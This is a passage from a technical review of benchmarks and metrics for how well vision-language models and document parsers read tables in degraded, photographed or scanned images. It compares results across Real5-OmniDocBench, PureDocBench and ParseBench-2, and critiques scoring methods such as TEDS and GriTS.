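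| Simulated photo | The screenshot with moiré and perspective tilt | 67.3 | 54.0 |

Noise lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.8 points and Qwen's by 4.4, for retention of 0.96 and 0.92. Splitting the table lowered both scores by about 5 points, more than noise did. Splitting changes the layout but leaves every character sharp, so it belongs with nesting rather than with blur. Averaging it with the noise scores would again mix the effects of layout and image quality.

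Masking some of the cells raised the two models' scores by 11.2 and 15.8 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that hiding cells reduces clutter and helps the model focus on the relevant ones. Masking also leaves fewer wrong cells to choose from and may reveal which cells matter. Either way, the gain fits the earlier finding from TableVision that much of the difficulty lies in locating the right cells. The masked version removes content and makes the task easier, so it isn't a degradation as defined here. Including it raises GPT-5.4's average from 70.7 over the other nine versions to 72.1 over all ten.

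The screenshots are the right baseline for measuring the effect of the camera artifacts, because the researchers made the simulated photos from them. Qwen scored 3.4 points lower on the photos than on the screenshots, and GPT-5.4 scored 2.1 points lower. Compared with the web version, GPT-5.4 had the larger drop, 6.3 points against Qwen's 1.5, but that comparison also includes the effect of having to read the question from the image.

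These losses are small partly because the images had to remain usable. The researchers adjusted the rendering settings until 97.2% of a sample of images were answerable, then checked all 30,000 images by hand and regenerated 912. Unreadable images are therefore unlikely to explain the losses, but the results provide little evidence about damage near the limit of what people can read.

Because each image gets a random mixture of damage, the noise score can't show which kind caused the loss. Qwen's 4.4-point loss might come almost entirely from tilted tables, which users could fix by straightening their scans, or from low resolution, which straightening wouldn't fix. The simulated photos have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they combine moiré with perspective tilt.

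### Combining TableVista's structures with its noise

TableVista reports scores by table structure for the clean web version, and scores by visual version for all structures combined. Neither the main text nor the appendices break scores down by both, so the published results don't show whether noise lowers scores more on complex tables than on simple ones.

Anyone can run this comparison, because Yang and colleagues have released the data. Each record includes the table, its structural type, the difficulty of the question and the locations of its images. A tester would run a model on the web and noise versions of the 300 simple and 1,000 complex questions, a total of 2,600 requests, then compare the losses within each level of difficulty.

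The result might still be inconclusive. If noise changes one answer in ten, in either direction, the difference between the losses on simple and complex questions has a margin of error of about 4 points. GPT-5.4's total loss from noise was only 2.8 points. The simple and complex questions also come from different tables, so matching them by difficulty solves only part of the problem. A more informative test would use the released tables to make flat versions of the 1,000 complex ones and apply stronger damage, one kind at a time.

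### Nested tables as text

TableEval is often relevant to discussions of nesting because it reports a drop of 10–15% on nested and hierarchical tables. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TableEval*, tested 19 language models on 2,325 questions about 617 tables. The models received the tables as Markdown text, so image quality played no part. The researchers' scores by table type show that the drop is much smaller for most complex tables:

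| Table type | Tables | Average of 19 models | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, the largest group of flat tables | 166 | 74.1 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| Concise, with merged cells | 99 | 69.4 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
| Hierarchical | 243 | 69.9 | 78.7 | 83.0 |
| Nested | 13 | 63.5 | 74.2 | 71.1 |

The average score was 14% lower on nested tables than on vertical tables, but only 6% lower on hierarchical tables and tables with merged cells. The 14% figure is based on just 13 nested tables. If the questions were spread evenly across tables, about 49 concerned nested tables, so a single model's score on them is uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction. Each table type also has its own questions, as in TableVista.

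Using Markdown may have made merged cells unnecessarily hard, because standard Markdown can't mark them. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify merged cells, it scored 34.1 with Markdown, 59.9 with LaTeX and 74.8 with HTML. An image shows merged cells directly, so TableEval's drop might be smaller if the same models saw pictures of the tables.

However, tables can be harder for models to read from images than from text. On the questions that Wu and colleagues designed to test understanding of table structure, GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer 63.0% of the time from LaTeX text and 42.7% from images. To check how a particular model is affected, a tester can add the HTML source as a third input alongside the clean and degraded images. If the model answers correctly from the HTML but not from the clean image of a nested table, it can follow the hierarchy but fails to recover it from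 the image.

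## Printing and photographing tables instead of simulating damage

Instead of simulating damage, a tester can print a clean table or display it on a screen, then scan or photograph it. The table's content stays the same, so the original questions, answers and transcriptions still apply. This gives a paired design with damage from real paper, lenses and sensors. The tester has less control over the damage than with software, which can rotate an image by exactly 2 degrees. Nobody can hold a phone that precisely or crumple two sheets the same way.

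### Real5-OmniDocBench

OmniDocBench is a public benchmark of document pages with annotations for text, tables, formulas and reading order. Version 1.5 has 1,355 pages of nine types, including academic papers, books and financial reports. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) captured every page again in five scenarios, producing 6,775 images. They released it in March 2026 and later added newer models. Models must transcribe whole pages, so the benchmark covers table recognition but not table question answering.

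| Scenario | Capture | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Office scanner | Standard; worn by repeated printing and scanning; slanted; stapled; bound |
| Warping | Phone photo of bent paper | Folded; rolled; crumpled; bent corner; curved like an open book |
| Screen photography | Phone photo of a display | Office monitor; professional display; laptop; tablet; phone |
| Illumination | Phone photo in poor light | Low light; shadow; color cast; flashlight; through a transparent material |
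| Skew | Phone photo at an angle | Tilt in two directions; rotation within the page; combined; extreme |

The researchers printed and scanned the pages on a Canon C5840 office machine at 1,200 dots per inch. They used A3 or A4 paper depending on the original page size, which kept the type in proportion. They took the photographs with Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO phones.

To find failed captures, the researchers ran several vision-language models on all the images and flagged any on which every model did extremely badly. People checked the flagged images and inspected the whole set three times, looking for wrong pages, missing content and pages turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers recaptured illegible images but kept those with moiré or a mild loss of sharpness, which are normal in phone photos.

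### Table scores from scanning to tilted photos

The scores below are for tables only. They use TEDS, the similarity score for transcribed tables, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Scanning | Warping | Screen | Illumination | Skew | Scanning to skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (May 2026) | 94.12 | 90.66 | 92.19 | 91.48 | 91.04 | −3.08 |
| GLM-OCR (February 2026) | 92.28 | 88.78 | 91.66 | 88.20 | 80.28 | −12.00 |
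| MinerU2.5-Pro (April 2026) | 90.57 | 88.36 | 91.44 | 90.76 | 81.07 | −9.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 87.37 | 87.20 | 87.65 | 88.14 | 88.06 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 85.19 | 85.95 | 85.85 | 86.05 | 83.41 | −1.78 |
| PP-StructureV3 (2025) | 79.06 | 47.40 | 47.82 | 58.19 | 25.27 | −53.79 |
| Marker-1.8.2 (2025) | 56.05 | 39.08 | 47.21 | 50.03 | 17.23 | −38.82 |

PP-StructureV3 and Marker, which chain separate tools for layout and text, scored less than a third as high on tilted photos as on scans. GLM-OCR fell from second on scans to fifth on tilted photos, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from fourth to second. Someone who chooses a model for phone photos by its score on scans could easily pick the wrong one.

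*TeleOCR* (Cai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for losses like these. Many document parsers first draw a rectangle around each region of the page and then read the regions one by one. A table on a tilted or curved page is no longer rectangular, so the rectangle may cut off part of it or include neighboring text. When the researchers flattened photographed pages before parsing them, these two-stage systems did substantially better. GLM-OCR, MinerU2.5-Pro and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 all work in two stages. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 copes better with tilt, possibly because version 1.5 introduced outlines with more points than a rectangle.

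In Cui and colleagues' results, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's table score was 3.46 points lower on warped pages than on scanned ones, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.17 lower and Qwen3-VL-235B's was 0.76 higher. These results don't support their claim that warping often lowers general models' table scores more than PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 still had the highest score on the warped pages because it had a large lead on the scanned ones.

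### The missing baseline

The paper doesn't report scores for the clean pages, so readers can't tell how much of their clean-page performance the models keep on degraded pages. The scanned pages are a poor substitute for a clean baseline because they include worn, slanted and stapled pages. The researchers ran some of the models on the clean set to check that they could reproduce published results, so at least some of the missing scores should exist.

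Scores from the newer OmniDocBench v1.6 can't replace the missing ones either, because v1.6 has 1,651 pages and matches a model's output to the reference differently. Qwen3-VL-235B has a table score of 83.07 on the clean v1.6 pages, lower than its score on the Real5 scans.

One model has a usable baseline for whole pages. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 94.5 overall on the clean pages of version 1.5. The same model scored 92.05 on Real5, so it retained 0.97 of its clean score for text, formulas and tables combined.

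The scanning and skew conditions also differ in device, because the scans come from an office machine and the tilted pages from phones. A phone photo taken from straight above in good light would be a better baseline for tilt, but Real5 has no such condition, and its illumination photos are the closest substitute. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored only 0.44 points lower on the tilted photos than on the illumination photos, so most of its 3-point loss from scanning to skew may come from the phone camera and not from the tilt. GLM-OCR scored 7.9 points lower and MinerU2.5-Pro 9.7, so tilt probably causes much of their loss.

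Real5 can show only roughly which distortion made a model fail, though Cui and colleagues say it can do so exactly. Each scenario mixes five variants, and the paper doesn't report scores for each variant or the angles of the tilted photos. The name "skew" is also misleading, because only one of its variants is a pure rotation within the page and most of the others involve perspective tilt. GLM-OCR's 12-point loss in this scenario is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a scan rotated by 2 degrees.

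### How the recaptures affect the scores

Using models to flag bad images can make a benchmark easier. The researchers recheck a blurred table that no model can read, and may photograph it again, but they don't recheck an equally blurred one that a single model happens to read. The three full inspections reduce this risk, but the researchers don't say which models they used to flag images or how many images they replaced.

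*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* compares the legibility of clean, simulated and real copies of pages in the PureDocBench benchmark without using model scores. The researchers used page shape to find 492 long pages whose text might become too small in a recaptured image. Two people then compared all three copies of each of these pages at full resolution. They judged 83 real copies unreadable, or 5.6% of the whole set, although the clean and simulated copies of those pages were legible.

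Removing the 83 illegible photos raised 51 models' scores on the real copies by an average of 2.3 points, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking. The check could have missed ordinary-sized pages that were out of focus.

Real5 also inherits any mistakes in the original annotations. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows mistakes in OmniDocBench v1.5's annotations, including invented text, missing words and wrong table structures. Such a mistake lowers a correct transcription's score in all five scenarios, so it affects the differences between scenarios less than the scores themselves.

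### Baidu's lead and newer results

Baidu built both Real5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, the highest-scoring model that Cui and colleagues tested. The company's developers knew which five kinds of damage the benchmark would cover, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

Wild-OmniDocBench provides an independent check because another team photographed the same source pages. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) describes how the researchers folded, bent and crumpled printed pages and photographed them in varied light. They also photographed pages on screens to add moiré and reflections. *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) had earlier used a similar "wild" version of OmniDocBench.

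| Model | Real5 tables, average of five scenarios | Wild-OmniDocBench tables |
|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR (August 2026) | not reported | 89.05 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (May 2026) | 91.9 | 85.76 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro (April 2026) | 88.4 | 85.46 |
| GLM-OCR (February 2026) | 88.2 | 81.31 |

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 leads MinerU2.5-Pro by 3.5 points on Real5 but by only 0.3 on Wild-OmniDocBench. Its lead on Real5 comes largely from the tilted photos, so the gap may be smaller on Wild-OmniDocBench because that set has less extreme tilt. All three models with scores on both sets do 3 to 7 points worse on Wild-OmniDocBench. Differences in scoring may explain some of this drop, but differences in how the photos were taken probably matter too.

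PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 no longer has the highest overall score on Real5. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) reported the model's score of 93.19 as a record in June. In September, *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reported 95.24 for Xiaomi's model, which also came first in each of the five scenarios and scored 94.46 on the tilted photos. These are whole-page scores, and the Xiaomi report doesn't give separate Real5 scores for tables.

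Xiaomi's result shows that another company can beat Baidu on Baidu's benchmark, but its system isn't independent of Baidu's. Xiaomi-OCR-0 uses Baidu's PP-DocLayoutV3 to find the regions on a page, and Xiaomi labeled its training data using the outputs of eight models, including Baidu's PaddleOCR-VL-1.6.

### Images from everyday use

Testers can also collect images that people have taken for their own purposes. These show the mixture of damage, layout and clutter that occurs in practice, but they usually have no clean original.

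*WildTableBench*, released in May 2026, is the main example for tables. Its developers searched Reddit, Pinterest and other sites for terms such as "train timetable" and "nutrition label", then used the results to find similar images through Bing and Yandex. GPT-5.2 drafted eight questions for each image, and people then wrote or substantially revised more than 95% of the final questions.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.9% and was the only model to get more than half of the questions right. Gemini 3 Flash scored 49.4%, GPT-5.2 46.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 45.7%, and the much older GPT-4o 5.7%.

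The difficulty of the tables and questions is a better explanation for these low scores than image quality. The developers removed low-quality images by hand and used GPT-4o to discard tables that were too simple, leaving dense, complicated tables, many of them probably quite legible. Some questions require adding up all the cells with a yellow background, or calculating a new total after removing certain rows. Accuracy also fell for cells further down or further to the right, which could happen even on a sharp screenshot.

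A tester could measure how much image quality matters by typing out each table, rendering it cleanly with the same layout and colors, and comparing a model's results on the two versions. This would be slow but feasible for 402 images. It wouldn't work where the only copy of a digit is illegible, so the comparison would leave out the worst damage.

Cui and colleagues describe WildDoc, a 2025 set of documents photographed in difficult light and against cluttered backgrounds, as another collection without matching originals. But its developers took the documents from established benchmarks, so it is closer to a recaptured set than to images found online.

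### Does simulated damage predict real damage?

Simulating damage takes less work than photographing printed tables, so it would be useful to know whether a model that handles simulated damage also handles real damage. One approach is to check whether a neural network represents the two kinds of image similarly. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, a 2025 paper that introduces the MLLM-IC benchmark, does this for motion blur.

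The researchers took 4,913 sharp photographs from RealBlur, a dataset that also has a truly blurred version of each scene, and added simulated motion blur to the sharp ones. They then compared the three sets using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This measure passes every image through a network trained to recognize objects and summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's internal features:

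FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means that the two sets have more similar features.

| Sets compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Real blur and simulated blur | 15.9 |
| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 |
| Sharp and simulated blur | 26.8 |

The simulated blur is closer to real blur than the sharp photographs are, but the researchers' conclusion that it is a faithful approximation seems too strong. The distance between real and simulated blur is still about 70% of the distance between real blur and no blur. Measuring the FID between two sets of photographs with real blur would help show how low this distance could reasonably go.

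Even a very low FID wouldn't show that models make the same mistakes on both kinds of image. FID compares whole collections of images, so it can't detect whether a particular 3 has turned into an 8. The test also used general photographs, one type of blur and one severity, and it didn't measure accuracy on the real blur. In Cheng and colleagues' pilot, types of damage matched for image similarity still had very different effects on accuracy.

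PureDocBench allows a more direct comparison because models transcribe the same pages after simulated and real damage. Over whole pages, 58 models lost an average of 3.34 points under simulated damage and 11.61 under real damage. For tables alone, the results for eight of them are:

| Model | Clean | Simulated | Real | Lost, simulated | Lost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 92.17 | 80.45 | 84.01 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
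| TeleOCR (August 2026) | 91.12 | 82.94 | 76.32 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026) | 90.76 | 88.84 | 82.45 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| OvisOCR2 (July 2026) | 90.10 | 84.94 | 73.70 | 5.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 87.69 | 85.15 | 79.63 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 86.76 | 85.31 | 81.96 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 82.87 | 80.33 | 69.75 | 2.5 | 13.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (May 2026) | 82.70 | 75.46 | 71.76 | 7.2 | 10.9 |

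Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol lost the same amount under simulated damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5 points more under real damage. Claude Opus 5 ranked twelfth of the 58 models on the simulated tables but first on the real ones. Its loss under simulated damage is oddly large, so failed or cut-off responses might be part of the cause.

Across the 57 models that produced any tables, the correlation between losses under simulated damage and losses in real photos is about 0.5, or 0.6 without Claude Opus 5. Models that lose more under simulation tend to lose more in real photos, but simulated losses don't explain most of the variation in real losses. Simulation better predicted the differences between broad groups of models, since general vision-language models lost the least under both kinds of damage and specialized multi-stage parsers lost the most.

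The difference in the size of the losses is less informative. The researchers simulated damage at moderate severity, and a stronger setting would presumably have produced larger losses. The 83 unreadable photos also account for about 2 points of the real loss. The two sets contain different kinds of damage as well, since the simulated copies include faxes, aged paper and bleeding ink, while the real ones are phone photos, screen photos and compressed screenshots. Some of the disagreement between the sets may come from this mismatch rather than from a flaw in the simulation.

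Some errors appeared only on the simulated copy of a page, and others only on the real photo. On a hotel dashboard with simulated uneven lighting, Gemini 3.1 Pro misread a growth rate of +11% as 112%, but it read the number correctly on the clean and real copies. On an angled photo of a creased menu, MinerU2.5-Pro left out the word "Hazelnut", which it had transcribed from the clean and simulated copies.

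DocPTBench, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. According to *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, it has simulated photographs of 981 OmniDocBench pages and real photographs of 100 of them, each under four conditions. Those 100 pages can be compared in clean, simulated and photographed form, but they are too few for a precise estimate, especially for tables.

A tester could check a simulation by photographing a printed table, measuring the tilt and blur in the photo, and applying the same amounts to the clean image. If a model gets the same questions wrong on both versions, the simulation is good enough for that model and that kind of damage. If it gets a similar number wrong but misses different questions, the simulation may still be useful for estimating the average drop in accuracy, but not for predicting which questions the model will get wrong.

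### Which kind of set to use

Simulated damage is the best way to find out which problem hurts a model and how much of it the model can tolerate. Only software can apply blur at six known strengths to the same 240 tables, and the tester can repeat the experiment when a new model comes out. Software is also the only practical way to test every combination of layout and image quality, because that takes many matched images.

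Recaptured pages are better than simulated ones for choosing between models that will process scans or phone photos. The PureDocBench results suggest that a tester who relies on simulation alone could pick the wrong model. A sample of tables is enough, since sixty tables in five conditions make 300 photos, perhaps a day's work for one person. One condition should be a flat page photographed from straight above in good light, so that the tester can separate the effect of the phone from that of tilt or shadow. A stand makes the angle measurable. The tester should also record the phone, distance and lighting, then check the photos for legibility in the same way as simulated images. With only 60 tables, small differences between models will still be uncertain.

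Everyday images from a company's own users are the right final check before it relies on a model. Images from Reddit and Pinterest are a poor guide to the quality of a particular firm's invoice images. The model's score on its users' images estimates how often it will be right in practice. If that score is too low, the tester has to go back to paired images to find out whether better photos would help.

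## Scoring the answers and the loss

To score a robustness test, the tester marks every answer or transcription and then compares the totals for clean and degraded images. Marking errors don't always cancel out in this comparison.

### Marking a single answer

The simplest rule is normalized exact match, in which software standardizes the model's answer and the reference answer in the same way and checks whether they are identical. Cheng and colleagues convert both to lowercase, collapse extra spaces, and delete all punctuation except decimal points and currency symbols. "Island." then matches "island", and "1,520" matches "1520".

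This rule rejects some correct answers, such as "the Island route" or "36.1 thousand". To reduce this, Cheng and colleagues add a hint about the expected format to each question, such as a dollar sign followed by a whole number. The rule can also accept wrong answers. As written, it deletes minus signs and parentheses, so a loss written as "(21,330)" matches a profit of "21,330". It also turns the German decimal "41,2" into "412". For tables, converting numbers to numeric values before comparing them is safer, with exact match kept for labels.

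Numerical tolerance accepts any answer within a set distance of the reference. It suits calculated answers, because rounding at different steps gives slightly different results. But it can accept misread values, as WildStruct's 0.5% rule can. In a six-digit number, misreading any one of the last three digits changes the value by less than 1%, so a 1% tolerance accepts the error.

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of document transcription, sets the tolerance by how a reader would get the value. For charts, it normally allows an error of 1% if the values are printed, and it can allow up to 2% of the range of the data if a reader has to estimate them from an axis. For table cells, it gives no credit for a number with any wrong digit. A table test can follow the same principle by requiring exact values for lookups and allowing for rounding only in calculations.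 If a question asks for a percentage to one decimal place and the answer is 12.4, accepting 12.3 to 12.5 is enough.

A language model can act as a fallback judge when exact match fails. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and had it judge whether the two answers meant the same thing. They checked 367 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with only three. This check must have covered a small part of the results, although they describe the 367 as all the cases that went to the judge. Eighteen systems answered 812 questions under 16 conditions, which makes about 234,000 answers, and GPT-4o judged roughly 15–20% of samples. They don't report whether the verdicts they checked included any on degraded images.

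Judges do worse on harder comparisons. Doulcet and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a page with two transcriptions and asked it to choose the better one or declare a tie. It usually chose a correct transcription over a faulty one, but when both had errors, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time. When two transcriptions differed only in harmless formatting, it often chose one instead of declaring a tie. The test used a small model and one judgment per comparison, so a stronger judge might do better. Still, it makes sense to use a judge only to decide whether two wordings are equivalent, and never to let it overrule a comparison of numbers.

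A lenient judge makes models look more robust. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on clean images and 60% on degraded ones, and the judge accepts a tenth of the wrong answers. The scores become 82% and 64%, and retention rises from 0.75 to 0.78, because the model gives more wrong answers on degraded images and the judge therefore accepts more of them. If a strict rule instead rejects a tenth of the right answers, the scores are 72% and 54%. Retention stays at 0.75, but the loss shrinks from 20 points to 18. A strict rule also distorts retention if the model words its answers differently on degraded images, for example by adding that the number is hard to read.

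### TEDS and the misread digit

Transcriptions need a score that gives partial credit, since few long tables come out perfect. TEDS, the usual choice, treats a table's HTML as a tree. The table is the top node, each row is a node below it, and each cell is a node below its row. The score is

TEDS = 1 − (edit distance) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

The edit distance is the lowest total weight of the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Inserting or deleting a node counts as 1. According to *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Scientific Literature Parsing* (2021), replacing the text of one cell with another counts as a fraction between 0 and 1, based on how many characters have to change. Replacing any other kind of node counts as 1.

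Take an invented table of passenger numbers:

| North | Island |
|---|---|
| 1520 | 1640 |

The tree has seven nodes: one table, two rows and four cells. If a model reads 1520 as 1820, one of the cell's four characters is wrong, so the edit distance is 0.25:

TEDS = 1 − 0.25/7 ≈ 0.964

Despite the high score, anyone who uses this transcription to find the busier route will answer North instead of Island. In a larger table with 20 rows and five columns, the tree has 121 nodes, and the same misreading lowers TEDS only to 0.998.

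TEDS can penalize a harmless difference much more than a wrong digit. HTML allows the tags `<thead>` and `<tbody>` around a table's header and body, and adding them changes nothing that a reader sees. But they add two nodes to the tree, so TEDS falls to 1 − 2/9, or 0.778, a penalty about six times as large as the one for the wrong digit.

GriTS, another common metric, compares grids of cells instead of trees. *ConRTF* (2026) describes its three versions, which compare the cells' spans, their positions on the page, or their text. The text version, GriTS-Con, looks for the longest sequence of characters that two cells share. For 1520 and 1820 that is "120", so the misread cell gets 0.75 and the other three get 1. GriTS ignores header tags, as *PubTables-v2* (2025) points out, while TEDS takes them into account. For the small table, the scores work out as follows:

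| Metric | 1520 read as 1820 | Correct text with header tags added |
|---|---|---|
| TEDS | 0.964 | 0.778 |
| S-TEDS (structure only) | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| GriTS-Con | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| All cells identical (yes = 1) | 0 | 1 |

The metric in the last row catches every wrong digit, but a table scores zero whether it has one error or fifty. A correct table also fails if the model writes a dash in an empty cell.

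TEDS works as intended. *Image-based table recognition* (2019) introduced it to replace a metric that barely changed when cells shifted to the wrong place and changed too much when cell text was altered. As the level of text alteration rose from 10% to 90%, TEDS fell steadily from 90% to 40%. It is a reasonable measure of how much of a table needs correcting, but it wasn't designed to show whether the figures are safe to use.

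TEDS also refers to more than one formula. *LIFT* (2026) divides the edit distance by the combined size of both trees and counts any change to a cell's text as a full edit. By that formula, the misread table scores 1 − 1/14, or 0.929. If the two tables have the same grid, the score can't fall below 0.5, however wrong the text is. TEDS scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula and treat header tags the same way.

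### ParseBench-2

ParseBench-2, released in November 2026, aims to make scores reflect how serious an error is. It comes from LlamaIndex, which sells a document parser called LlamaParse. Antonio Jimeno Yepes, a co-author, helped invent TEDS.

Doulcet and colleagues started from the penalties and worked back to the metric. They listed the ways in which a transcription can differ from the original and decided how many points, out of 100, each difference should cost. For tables, the list looks like this:

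| Level | Examples | Number of types | Required drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Wrong digit, swapped column headers, missing row | 27 | At least 10 |
| Major | Missing value, lost merged cell, dropped unit | 18 | At least 5 |
| Minor | Empty row added, thousands separators removed | 9 | 1 to 25 |
| Harmless | Extra HTML tags, dash in an empty cell | 5 | None |

The paper sets aside three more types of error as debatable, including writing a table in Markdown, which can't mark merged cells. The severity levels are the company's own judgment, and the paper isn't fully consistent about them. It lists a transposed table, with rows and columns exchanged, as a critical error but elsewhere calls it a major one.

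To test a metric, the researchers took correct transcriptions of 100 pages, made one change at a time, and checked whether the score fell by the required amount. They combined the results into an index:

index = 100 × [1 − (0.5 × critical + 0.3 × major + 0.2 × minor + harmless)]

Each word in the formula stands for the share of cases at that level in which the metric missed its target. A perfect metric scores 100. On tables, the new metric scored 87.8. The best alternative, T-LAG, which compares neighboring cells, scored 58.2. GTRM, the table metric from the first version of ParseBench, scored −9.7.

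GTRM, which averages GriTS with a comparison of whole rows, penalizes harmless changes too much and some real errors too little. It took points off for 80% of the harmless changes, while the new metric took points off for none. A transposed table in which every value kept its labels got 13.2 from GTRM, less than a table with half its rows missing. But a table of 459 cells with ten wrong numbers still got 98.7.

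The index gives harmless changes as much weight as all three levels of error together, so a metric that gave every table the same score would get 0. In a smaller comparison of 28 metrics on five pages, S-TEDS scored 12, and TEDS scored −39 even with normalized HTML. This doesn't make S-TEDS the better choice for someone who needs correct figures, since it doesn't measure whether the figures are correct. T-LAG scored 3 on those five pages and 58.2 on the larger set, so the results depend heavily on which pages the researchers use.

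### How the new metric treats a wrong number

The metric stores each value together with its row labels and column headers. In the earlier ferry table with summer and winter columns, one entry would be "Island; 2024, Summer; 23.9". If a model puts 23.9 under 2023, the entry no longer matches, although every digit is correct. The metric therefore suits tables with multi-level headers.

Software then pairs the transcribed entries with the reference entries and gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, based on how similar the labels and values are. A number in a different format gets 0.9 for its value, a number without its unit 0.5, and a number with a wrong digit 0. The software uses these weights to calculate a content score, which also falls when entries are missing or invented, and then subtracts up to 0.3 if the rows are out of order.

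A cap then limits the result, and the final score is whichever is lower, the content score or the cap:

cap = 1 − 0.10 × critical − 0.05 × major − min(0.15, 0.01 × minor)

Here each word stands for the number of errors at that level. The first error at a level counts in full. In a table with more than 80 cells, each later error at that level counts as 80/N of an error, where N is the number of cells. If the ten wrong numbers in the 459-cell table are spread over many columns, they count as 1 + 9 × 80/459, or about 2.57 critical errors. The cap is then 74.3, compared with GTRM's 98.7.

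Nearly all of the agreement with the required penalties comes from the cap. The cap alone gets 87.5 on the index, compared with 50.0 for the content score alone and 87.8 for the two together. A tester who already uses TEDS could get much of the benefit by also counting wrong values and values under the wrong header.

If three or more cells in a column have errors of the same level, the metric counts them as a single column error. This is sensible when a model has misread a format throughout the column. But a watermark running down a column can cause several unrelated misreadings, and the cap would then fall by no more than it does for one wrong digit. The content score still falls with each error, but the tester should also count wrong cells separately.

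The comparison also favors the new metric. AI coding agents revised the metric repeatedly until it met more of the targets. For example, it at first gave too small a penalty when a model read 35 as 3.5. After a revision, it met the target for this error on 98% of tables, up from 56%. Doulcet and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison uses the scenarios from that development work. Nobody tuned TEDS or T-LAG this way. A fairer comparison would use errors and pages that were not used in the tuning.

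LlamaIndex's own parser came first in the benchmark's overall ranking, with 90.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 85.7. On tables the two were much closer:

| System (November 2026 results) | Table score | Table pages where the cap set the score |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 94.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.1 | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low reasoning) | 92.8 | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (low reasoning) | 92.2 | 22% |
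| GPT-5.6 Terra (low reasoning) | 79.6 | 55% |

The last column covers only the main collection of table pages, while the table scores also include four harder collections. On more than half of those pages, GPT-5.6 Terra recovered more of the content than its final score suggests, because serious errors lowered the score. The pages include scans but have no clean counterparts, so these figures don't measure retention. A tester could measure it by applying the same metric to transcriptions of clean and degraded copies of a table.

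### Points lost and share retained

The absolute drop is the number of points a model loses, and the relative drop is that loss as a share of its clean accuracy:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − degraded accuracy

relative drop = (clean accuracy − degraded accuracy) / clean accuracy = 1 − retention

Absolute and relative drops can rank models differently. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25%. One that falls from 40% to 28% loses 12 points, but its relative drop is 30%. The absolute drop is more useful to a company that wants to know how many extra errors to expect per 100 questions. The relative drop shows what share of its accuracy on clean images a model loses.

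Guessing inflates retention. On yes-or-no questions, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 65% has a retention of 0.81. But guessing alone would give 50%, so the model's lead over guessing has halved, from 30 points to 15. Questions that ask for a specific number largely avoid this problem.

A test with many conditions also needs a way to summarize the results. For their benchmark of general images, Saxena and colleagues report the largest absolute drop in accuracy over all 133 settings and the largest drop at low severity. They also report a severe-failure rate, the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. This rate depends less on any single condition than a maximum does. The drop at low severity is probably the most relevant for office scans, which rarely have extreme damage.

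### OCR-Robust's three measures

Cheng and colleagues call their benchmark OCR-Robust. Each system answers the same questions on clean images and under 15 conditions: the five types of damage from the pilot, at three severities each. If A is the accuracy on clean images and Aᵢ is the accuracy under condition i, both in percent, the measures are

average retention = (1/15) × Σ min(Aᵢ / A, 1)

worst-case retention = (lowest Aᵢ) / A

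combined index = ∛(A/100 × average retention × worst-case retention)

The cube root makes the index a geometric mean, so one low factor lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

The results below are for the 330 questions about charts, geometry diagrams and tables. All the models are from 2025 except PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, which is from 2026. Accuracy in the worst condition is clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention.

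| System | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention | Accuracy in worst condition | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.52 | 0.980 | 0.860 | 61.5 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 69.70 | 0.977 | 0.870 | 60.6 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.82 | 0.876 | 0.717 | 51.5 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.18 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 48.8 | 0.758 |
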